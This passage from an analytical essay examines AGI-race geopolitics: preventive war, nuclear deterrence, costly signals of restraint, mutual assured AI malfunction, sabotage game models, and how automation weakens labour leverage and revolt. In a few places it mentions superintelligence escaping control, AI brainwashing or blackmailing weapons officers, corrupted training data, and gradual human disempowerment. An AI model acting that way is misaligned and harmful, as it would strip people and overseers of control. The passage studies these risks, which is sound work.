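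Some of those attacks will hit states that were not arming. Debs and Monteiro find that such mistakes become more likely as preventive war becomes more effective, because a government that expects an easy success needs less evidence to attack. Similarly, in the worked example, a state that attacks when it considers its decline just over 21% likely will be wrong almost four times in five. If war destroyed half of future value instead of a fifth, the state would wait until that probability reached about 42%.

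Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its computers are serving customers, training a more capable model or designing weapons. Better algorithms may leave no outward sign. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike, and so mixed together, that monitoring an agreement would mean looking into a rival's military and economic secrets.

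Two other contributors disagree about whether speed helps. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far anyone has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security, and a state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel compelled to strike first. Debs and Monteiro's theory supports Kreps on openness but gives little support for speed, because a faster shift in power leaves less time to detect it and make concessions, and competitors in a hurry have reasons to keep secrets.

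Poor information may also restrain an attacker. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A nuclear programme has a recognisable goal, a working bomb, whereas an AI programme may produce a slightly better model every few weeks, each a poor reason on its own to go to war. A cautious government could keep postponing the decision until it was too late to attack, which would favour the leader in AI.

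### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

Fearon, who described the commitment problem thirty years earlier, doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear states enough to matter. In his chapter of the same collection, he argues that a country able to destroy some of an invader's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the invader's drones are. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The far larger American arsenal has given the United States no noticeable power to coerce North Korea.

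AGI could change this only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real target. If a strike required 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the whole strike would have only a 37% chance of working. Backups would raise that figure, but the opponent could lower it again with decoys. The attacker could not reliably estimate the odds. A cyber attack on the opponent's command system would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

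An opponent could also get around a defence by building missiles that change course at random, or by delivering bombs without missiles. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and Fearon asks why a desperate state could not do the same with small nuclear devices. Turning an idea into a weapon also takes time, because people have to build factories, work out many details and train forces to use it.

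He does not claim that nuclear states would stop threatening one another. He compares war in the past to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the issue. In terms of the worked example, nuclear weapons reduce the temptation to attack by making war more destructive and by keeping a state that falls behind from becoming helpless.

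The argument is convincing for AI that people can describe in some detail, but weaker for superintelligence. Fearon admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons. He replies that if one may imagine any ability that physics allows, there is nothing left to discuss. That is a fair complaint about method, but it does not show that such abilities are impossible. The argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons. Most countries have none, so a dominant AI power might still coerce or conquer them. The countermeasures are dangerous too. If frightened governments hid bombs in each other's cities, they might prevent conquest but still cause a catastrophic accident.

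Even if Fearon is right, leaders might not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. Katzke and Futerman observe that if a rival shared race advocates' belief in a decisive military advantage, and cared above all about its survival, it would have good reason to attack before the race ended.

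### Three dangers in one race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state racing to build AGI faces three risks: being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI. They are undecided about the risk of war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. Cyber attacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres in response to apparently harmless research. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

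An AI race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might already have suffered a cyber attack without noticing. Faster weapons leave less time to think, and a state falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States could already end up fighting, so an AI race could raise the stakes of a dispute that began over something else. These dangers do not depend on AI being able to disarm a nuclear state, and Fearon's argument does little to address them.

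The risk of losing control of AI creates a separate motive for attack. A government might trust its rival's intentions completely and still fear that the rival's superintelligence would escape and harm everyone. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. A promise to respect other countries' borders would not calm this fear, because a government that had lost control of its AI could not keep the promise. The two rivals could share the fear, which gives them some reason to slow down together. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking a race that everyone could lose.

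### Promises of restraint

Defences around data centres make an attack less likely to succeed, and threats of retaliation give the attacker more to lose. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could instead remove the motive for an attack, by convincing its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival even if it could. If they believed this, the commitment problem would largely disappear.

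They identify two obstacles. The power shift problem is that a promise must still bind the country that made it after that country has become far stronger, when penalties that seem severe today may seem trivial. The type shift problem is that a country's intentions can change. A peaceful president may lose an election to an aggressive one, or become aggressive as domination comes within reach.

One approach is to send a costly signal, a promise that the sender loses something by making or by breaking. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal.

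| Signal | When the state pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public vow | only if it breaks the promise | loss of reputation may not matter to a dominant state |
| Sunk cost | at once, whatever it does later | an aggressive state will pay too |
| Instalment cost | later, whatever it does | an aggressive state will pay too |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | at once, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | the deposit must exceed the gains from domination |

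Their models show why a government can't prove its restraint simply by spending money. Suppose war would cost the leading state 20, and domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive government would pay up to 120, because peace also gives it time to become dominant. The aggressive government will therefore pay any sum the restrained one will, so the payment doesn't reveal which kind of government is paying. A deposit or a public vow can work better because it changes what the state will want to do later, but in this example the penalty for breaking the commitment would have to be at least 100.

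A deposit could consist of AI chips in another country, which the United States could use remotely and the host could destroy if the United States broke its word. It is hard to decide how large the deposit should be. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 10% of a year's output today would be worth only 1% of a year's output then. A dominant state might also seize the chips back, though it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its adversary.

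Even a well-designed signal of restraint can fail to prevent an attack, because a restrained government may later turn aggressive (type shift). In Patell and Guest's model, the rival attacks if the chance of this shift is greater than *c*/*V*, where *c* is the rival's loss from war and *V* is its loss if the other state dominates it. The threshold is 20% if war would be a fifth as damaging to the rival as domination, and 80% if it would be four-fifths as damaging.

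A more ambitious approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, would make domination difficult or impossible instead of merely expensive. For example, American AI systems might lack the abilities needed to dominate others, or refuse to use them even on a president's orders. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check the known systems and confirm that no secret ones existed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Even if a guarantee overcame these problems, a mistake in it would be hard to correct, as it would be in AI systems that enforce a bargain between partners.

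Patell and Guest also suggest measures that need no new technology, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how an AI should behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. A law giving Congress that say would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. A sudden strike by machines might fall outside that definition, because it might involve no service members in combat and be expected to end within days.

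They accept that reassurance would be very hard if adversaries were certain that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and want to use it. They think real adversaries would be less sure, and would need only enough reassurance to make waiting look better than war. The destructiveness of nuclear war supports their argument, since a rival that stands to lose almost as much by fighting as by submitting can tolerate a great deal of doubt. But the argument does not apply to a state that sees a way to attack without losing much, such as sabotage, which is the basis of the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction.

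Concentrated control would make these promises harder to believe. Several of Patell and Guest's measures depend on Congress, voters or officials who could object if the president broke a promise. A ruler who no longer needed any of them could break a promise without their consent. If the inner circle could replace the ruler overnight in a coup, a foreign government would also have to trust whoever might come next. A very secure ruler would reduce that worry, but only by removing most of the people who could hold the ruler to a promise. A council whose members could each veto an attack might be more convincing, if foreigners could verify the veto.

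### Accepting the dominant power

States that cannot stop a rival, or would lose too much by trying, may accommodate it instead. They might accept its demands, join its alliance, or give up some independence in return for access to its AI. This may be the only realistic option for most countries, since they have neither leading AI companies nor the means to attack those of a great power.

In the worked example, a state that waits ends up accommodating its rival, and the terms can be poor. When war would destroy a fifth of all value, the weakened state ends up with 8% of what there is to share. When war would destroy four-fifths, it ends up with 2%, because its threat to fight is worth less. A more destructive war therefore makes peace more likely but worsens the weakened state's terms. The example exaggerates how poor those terms are by giving all the bargaining power to the stronger side.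 If Fearon's comparison with an auction is right, a nuclear state could hold out for much better terms by threatening to take risks that the dominant power would rather avoid.

Accommodation is more attractive if the dominant state's success also benefits others. Patell and Guest give the example of cures for diseases and suggest that American diplomats emphasise such shared gains. Accommodation is also more attractive if the dominance looks temporary. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs protection only until then, so it may accept a promise that it would not trust for a century.

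A state can also let others win the race and plan to catch up afterwards. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies develop AGI first and expecting to put it to better use. China's priority would then be to spy on those companies, and attacking them would be self-defeating. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a related strategy for the United States, which is to become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

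These choices would keep the peace for a time, but a follower that was stealing model weights or waiting to catch up would not have permanently accepted the dominant state's rule. As the follower closed the gap, the dominant state would have to decide whether to use force to keep its monopoly, and Burdette and Demelash consider this the more dangerous decision.

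## Theory of mutual sabotage between states

A state that fears a rival's AI could sabotage it without going to war, for example by corrupting its training data, bribing an engineer or cutting the power to a data centre. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening this kind of sabotage. The term comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a report by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. They liken it to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

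### How the threat would work

When one state races towards sole possession of superintelligence, its rivals fear that the AI could harm everyone if the state loses control of it, and that the state could dominate them if it keeps control. They therefore have a reason to disable the project before it finishes, even if they cannot tell which outcome is more likely. Their methods range from covertly degrading training runs to physically disabling the machines. A state that foresees this should not make the attempt, so if deterrence works, its rivals do not have to carry out the sabotage.

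A short calculation shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let *G* be what a state would gain from dominance, *K* what it would lose if rivals sabotaged its project, and *s* the chance that they would succeed. The threat deters a state that cares only about its average outcome if

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *K*).

If a state values dominance at 100 and loses 10 when its project is wrecked, rivals need more than about a 91% chance of successful sabotage to deter it. Under mutual assured destruction, the loss might be 1,000, and a chance of retaliation just over 9% would deter it. Sabotage does so much less damage than nuclear war that a state might reasonably gamble on escaping it. Rivals could threaten something worse, but carrying out that threat would endanger them too.

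Hendrycks and his co-authors claim in their abstract that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI states, but in their answers to common questions they say only that it may soon exist. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Mazarr observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China seems to expect a sudden defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Successful deterrence would also look peaceful, but it requires leaders to hold back because they fear sabotage, and there is little sign of that. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite a White House plan that stresses national leadership in AI,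 and Google co-founder Sergey Brin's call for 60-hour weeks to win the race.

### What the threat requires

The threat of sabotage can deter only if states can detect dangerous projects, reach the machines that run them, recognise when to attack, and keep an attack from escalating into war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND written soon after the proposal appeared, raises objections that bear on all four conditions. Mazarr's later essay restates them.

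Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to be more transparent so that projects are easier to see. This would only partly address the critics' doubts about intelligence gathering, because it would not reveal secret sites. A government also may not know what its own companies are doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* concludes that a state that cannot see into its own AI industry cannot prove to a rival that it is keeping an agreement. It recommends licences, facility audits, compulsory incident reports and registers of computing power, partly because they would produce the evidence that foreign governments need.

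A rival's AI data centres may be harder to attack than to detect. Rehman and colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a bombing campaign but a weaker one to covert sabotage, since a saboteur could spoil an important training run without attacking every data centre. The developer could, however, restart from a saved copy on other machines. A government that threatens covert sabotage may also not be believed unless it reveals how it would break into the rival's systems, which would help the rival keep it out.

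A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block an attack, which Mazarr describes as a veto over the other side's strategy. Rivals who foresee this have to act early, when they have the least evidence that an attack is necessary.

Mazarr doubts that there is a clear threshold for attack, which fits his expectation that superintelligence will emerge from a thousand small steps and arrive in some fields long before others. One possible threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI improves AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard this as especially dangerous. It is more definite than "superintelligence", but a state could approach it gradually. For example, a rival could not tell from Anthropic's figure of 26% for research that AI does with little supervision whether to become alarmed at 50%, 90% or 99%.

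The RAND critics fear escalation most. They expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, so that a misunderstanding could start a war, and they call the result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on a permanent threat to strike first. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. Both measures would limit the harm from an attack, but the lower death toll would also make attacking more tempting.

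Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Part of the case for MAIM is that the alternatives are worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares it with leaving AI development alone, a voluntary moratorium, and a project to secure a monopoly for one country. A moratorium needs some means of enforcement, and a monopoly project would give rivals a reason to attack even if no one had named the doctrine. This is a good reply to people who favour a race for dominance, but it is less effective against Mazarr, who also rejects such a race and thinks that preparing for sabotage would make war more likely.

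### Games in which both sides can sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The payoffs below are invented to match this description, with the American payoff first in each pair.

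| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **United States sabotages** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 5 from cooperating and 6 from sabotage. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from cooperating and 2 from sabotage. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China, so each ends up with 2 when each would have had 5 if both had cooperated.

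In MAIM, sabotage punishes a bid for dominance, and the fear of it keeps the peace. When peace fails in this game, however, both sides sabotage each other even if neither has made such a bid. This is because the players choose once and at the same time, so neither can respond to what the other does.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that might follow a breakthrough in AGI. Suppose that sabotaging a cooperative rival brings a state 20 instead of 6, because it gets such a weapon first. Mutual sabotage remains the equilibrium, but the states would find it harder to keep any agreement to cooperate.

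In standard theory, repetition can help sustain cooperation because players can punish cheating later. Suppose the states play every year and respond to a single act of sabotage by sabotaging each other forever. A state gets 5 a year from cooperating, or 6 once from cheating and 2 a year afterwards. Cooperation is then the better choice if each state values next year's payoff at 25% or more of the same payoff this year. With the wonder weapon, the minimum rises to 83%.

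Root nevertheless finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse. One possible reason is that the players expect the game to end. For instance, AGI might arrive in any year and make later punishment impossible. If a state values each year at 90% of the year before, cooperation in the example with the wonder weapon fails once the yearly chance of AGI arriving exceeds about 7%. Without the weapon, cooperation fails above about 72%.

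RAND's model of mutual restraint, in which states can comply, race openly or cheat in secret until AGI arrives, has a similar result. As rivals come to believe that AGI is near, they expect to have less time to punish cheating before it arrives, so penalties may deter cheating only if they continue afterward.

The next game allows pre-emptive strikes, which are meant to forestall an expected attack. Suppose each state values peace at 5, striking first at 3 and being struck first at 0. A state that prefers peace will still strike if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so. The rival can make the same calculation, so a false alarm that frightened both could start a war neither wanted.

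Root's final game adds dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. These could make it rational to cooperate on non-proliferation. Suppose that, in the table, sabotage by either side leads to secrecy and haste that lower each country's expected payoff by 2. If its rival cooperates, a country now gets 5 by cooperating and 4 by sabotaging. If its rival sabotages, it gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by sabotaging. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are both equilibria, so a shared danger makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each country still has to believe that the other will cooperate.

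### When a shared danger fails to deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to a less hopeful conclusion. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits will probably survive, provided that both sides can retaliate. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of success is greater than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π,

where *I* is the cost of launching it, π is its chance of success and *D* is the loss if it fails. If launching costs 1 and the strike has an even chance, success must be worth more than 102 when failure costs 100, and more than 1,002 when failure costs 1,000.

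In the same model, a race to AGI is different because waiting does not lower the risk of catastrophe. The rival continues anyway, and the loser can expect almost nothing if the winner controls its AI. A greater danger therefore gives neither state a reason to wait. This conclusion depends on one state's restraint not affecting the other. If each state could make its restraint conditional on the other's, or if one could stop the other's project, waiting might reduce the danger.

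It also matters whose AI could cause the catastrophe. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, if only the winner's AI could cause one, a mutual pause is the sole equilibrium only when catastrophe is certain. The essay finds that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause one, a mutual pause is the sole equilibrium over a range of high probabilities. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. That could be true in a game where a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, but not in one where only the winner's could.

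The models can show which assumptions matter, but not what the true payoffs are or how frightened leaders would behave. RAND has begun to study that behaviour with Breakwater, a game in which players may attack a competitor's AI programme. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the game.

### The choice to accelerate

Abraham and colleagues leave out sabotage and model only how fast countries choose to develop AGI. Two identical countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one develops AGI first and receives *A*, while the other adopts the technology later and receives *B*. Both amounts are positive, so the second country also gains.

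A simplified version shows when the equilibrium changes. Suppose the countries have equal chances if they make the same choice, a country that holds back alone wins with probability *x*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival then pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and the cautious country wins 20% of the time, the left side is 1.8. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the loss from the danger of acceleration is 1 and when it is 3.

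| Choices | Danger costs 1 | Danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| It holds back alone | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Both accelerate | 6.0 | 4.0 |

When the harm from the danger is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. When the harm is 3, a country prefers to hold back if its rival does, so an agreement can last, though both might still accelerate out of mistrust. The outcome depends on the perceived harm of acceleration compared with the advantage of being first. Abraham and colleagues state their main result the same way.

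Governments could also reduce the gain from accelerating alone. If the loser's payoff rose from 4 to 7, perhaps because the winner promised to share the technology, that gain would fall to 0.9, and restraint could hold even when the danger reduced payoffs by only 1. Reliable sabotage would reduce the gain by raising *x*. If a rival could always cancel the head start a country gained by accelerating, *x* would rise to 50%, and even a small danger would make restraint an equilibrium.

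This suggests that sabotage could play a narrower role than permanent mutual threat, by backing an agreement that both sides already had some reason to keep. But the model assumes that the countries are equal and perceive the same risks. A leading country that was confident of winning, or that thought its own AI was safe, would have less reason to agree.

### Resilience as an alternative

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of resilience, called AGI Rideout, draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War. The United States would protect its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter adversaries' military uses of AI, while keeping future leaders' options open.

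A government that believes the winner will take everything could start a crisis out of fear. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that countries become unpredictable when they act on expectations about a technology that does not yet exist. Resilience reduces this danger because a country that can survive a setback has less reason to act on every alarming report.

Mazarr proposes a similar policy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would watch Chinese progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. It would also disperse, hide, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure, and prepare society to keep working through attacks and accidents. Any attacker would have to expect retaliation.

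Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium conflict with MAIM because they aim to protect data centres from attack, while MAIM depends on each side being able to damage the other's projects. If both countries became equally resilient, neither would gain much from an attack. If only the leading country became more resilient, its rival might see the defences as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before they were complete. Hiding data centres would also make restraint harder to verify.

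The choice between them depends largely on how AI develops. If progress is gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, a country that falls behind in one field has time to respond, and resilience seems the safer policy. If a lead of a few months could become a decisive strategic advantage, resilience would protect the leading country, and its rival might have no later chance to stop it.

### Preserving a balance or delaying dominance

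After a single act of sabotage, the leading state usually still has the engineers, the methods and most of the computing power that put it ahead. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, about the average gap that Epoch AI finds between American and Chinese models, and both countries progress at the same rate. An attack that stops the leader's work for three months would leave it four months ahead, and the rival would need three such attacks to take the lead.

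If automated research lets the leader progress *g* times as fast as its rival, the rival has to keep the leader's project idle for a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the time to stop the gap from growing. That is half the time if the leader works twice as fast, and 90% of the time if it works ten times as fast. The rival also has to keep succeeding while the leader's defences improve. If it needed one successful operation a year, each with a 90% chance of success, its chance of succeeding ten years in a row would be about 35%.

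Actual sabotage would therefore be more likely to delay dominance than to prevent it. The threat of sabotage could preserve a balance for longer if it deterred states from seeking dominance at all, but the threat would have to stay credible as AI changed. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves expect only a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

A delay could still matter if the follower used it to catch up. Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals might use bribery, extortion or sympathetic employees to steal an American project's research instead of attacking the project. Theft could preserve a balance better than sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage and also helps the follower. The follower would still need enough computing power to use what it stole, and would have to steal again whenever the leader made another important advance.

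Fear of spies and saboteurs could also lead each government to restrict access to its AI, despite the risk that the few people who still had access would seize power. Two states could then remain evenly matched while fewer people controlled each one.

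## Theory of unemployment, leverage and revolt

Restricting access to AI would leave most of a country's people with no say over it, while the same AI might take their jobs. Mass unemployment would give them a stronger motive to revolt, because losing their income would make them resentful and leave them with less to lose. But it would also take away some of their means to revolt, because people without jobs cannot strike.

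### What people can withhold

People have labour leverage when rulers and firms need their work, taxes or military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need has kept governments and economies serving human interests, perhaps more than elections have. The effect is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

A strike puts pressure on an employer until the two sides settle, but if AI can take over the strikers' work by the next morning, the pressure ends then. Boycotts also lose force, because a company loses little revenue when people without wages stop buying. Partial automation could instead give each of the few remaining workers more leverage. If software did nine-tenths of the work at an electricity company and 50 engineers did the rest, those 50 could still cut off the supply.

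Taxes give people leverage because a government that wants more revenue needs productive citizens, and it relies on most of them to pay willingly. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect governments to draw more of their revenue from companies that make or use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine suggest that it would be a warning sign if corporate taxes reached similar shares. A tax strike by people with no taxable income would cost the government nothing. The leverage would pass to the owners of AI companies, unless the ruler already controlled those companies.

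States that needed large, motivated armies had a reason to educate ordinary people and extend their political rights. Drago and Laine use an ancient example to show how weapons can change that need. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron later let states arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. AI-controlled forces would concentrate power as bronze did if no one but a government could afford them. Drago and Laine also mention that rebels with cheap drones could defeat an existing army.

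Officials, police and soldiers can refuse orders, apply a harsh law leniently or stand aside during an uprising. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the groups those people come from. Only a minority of people have this leverage, and they keep it when workers elsewhere in the economy lose their jobs. They lose it if machines that obey the ruler replace them.

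### When revolt pays

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that elites may create a democracy when citizens threaten revolution, repression is costly and nobody believes promises of concessions. *Political Economy Lecture 8* (Acemoglu, 2019) gives a simple model of the threat, in which a revolt always succeeds but permanently destroys a share μ of the country's productive capacity, and the citizens receive everything that remains.

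If the elite takes a share θ of income, everyone else receives 1 − θ. A revolt would give them 1 − μ, so they gain from it when θ > μ. An elite that wants to avoid revolt therefore has to keep its share at or below μ, a limit economists call the revolution constraint.

Real revolts can fail. If a revolt succeeds with probability π and leaves the rebels with nothing when it fails, it pays when

π(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

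Suppose a revolt would destroy half of all income. An elite that takes 40% is safe, because the others would give up 60% for at most 50%. If automation raises the elite's share to 90%, the others gain on average by revolting once the chance of success exceeds 20%. At a 99% share, the threshold falls to 2%.

The elite can respond with redistribution, which lowers θ after transfers, or with automated policing, which lowers π. To keep ordinary people from revolting, their share of income must be at least π(1 − μ).

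| Chance that revolt succeeds | Share needed if revolt destroys half of income | Share needed if it destroys 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

If the elite takes 90% of national income, a revolt would destroy half of that income, and the rebels have an even chance of winning, then peace requires a transfer of another 15% of national income. Surveillance and drones that cut the rebels' chance to 20% would make the transfer unnecessary, so a selfish ruler would choose them if they cost less than 15% of that income.

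AI could also change how much a revolt destroys. Rebels who captured working data centres and robots might take over most of the economy intact. But a ruler who could erase the model weights and disable the chips could threaten to leave them with almost nothing. If a revolt destroyed 90% of income, the rebels would be no better off, even if the elite had been taking 90% of it.

Another assumption is that the citizens share whatever survives. This is doubtful in an automated country, because whoever took command of the machines would need the other rebels no more than the old ruler did. If the rebels expect their leaders to keep half of what remains, the chance of success they require doubles from 20% to 40% in the example with a 90% elite share.

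The constraint also treats the population as if it made a single decision. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, criticises Acemoglu and Robinson for ignoring the collective action problem. One person joining a protest of a million hardly affects the outcome but risks arrest, and would benefit from a victory even if they stayed at home. A population can therefore have a strong shared interest in revolt while each member has good reason not to take part.

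People who are willing to join a revolt still need to know that others will join them. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a theory of why capitalism has outlasted predictions of its end, uses a standard model of this problem. Suppose each person who takes part gives up half of what success would be worth to them. If everyone knows how strong the regime is, a revolt may topple any regime that a large enough turnout could defeat. If people have only their own uncertain impressions of its strength, revolts succeed only against regimes that would fall to less than half the population. If each participant instead gives up 90% of what success would be worth, revolts succeed only where less than a tenth of the population would be enough.

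A public event that everyone knows everyone else has seen, such as a large demonstration, can make coordination possible again. Automated policing could work against this by making protest riskier and breaking up demonstrations early. Ova thinks personalised news feeds already have a similar effect because people no longer see the same things, but concedes that social media can also help protesters find one another.

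### Rulers who do not need people

Drago and Laine predict an "intelligence curse", in which rulers and companies that earn their income from AI stop investing in people. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. A rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, gains little from educating people it hardly taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil can run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people in its army and offices. They also argue that keeping humans in jobs where people prefer them would not solve the problem. Parents may always want human teachers, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has no financial reason to fund schools.

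Some oil states have nevertheless treated their people well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person and long-serving autocrats, but Oman expanded its public services quickly while the president of Equatorial Guinea kept the wealth within a small circle. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute such generosity to credible threats of revolt. If they are right, a ruler who does not need people may still look after them for fear of revolt, but automated policing could remove that fear too.

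Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, a broader process that can happen without a selfish ruler. Companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, so each gives up a little human control to compete. Companies then use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to give up more control. A country could become richer, safer and better administered while its elections mattered less and less. Its politicians might depend on AI to tell them what laws to pass and even what the existing law was. The politicians would then have lost control too, and it would be doubtful whether any person held concentrated control.

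Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that did not. A ruler with a decisive strategic advantage would not face that risk and could be generous, but nothing would force them to be. Drago and Laine remark that greed, like competition, has no natural stopping point.

According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about AI agents, people will still be able to vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or limit the size of AI-run companies. Norway gives this argument some support, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and its people have shared in the wealth. The argument is weaker under concentrated control of AI. An election removes a ruler only if the ruler leaves, and until now rulers who wanted to stay have had to worry that soldiers and officials would refuse to serve them.

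Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as onlookers. These accounts describe many ways for AI's effects to reinforce themselves but none for an alarmed public to reverse them. In Britain, the Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811–12 and farm workers attacked threshing machines two decades later, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. These cases make it implausible that people would give up their influence without a fight, but Jedlička accepts that the early machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The Hollywood writers could strike because they still had work to withhold.

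### Who would lead a revolt

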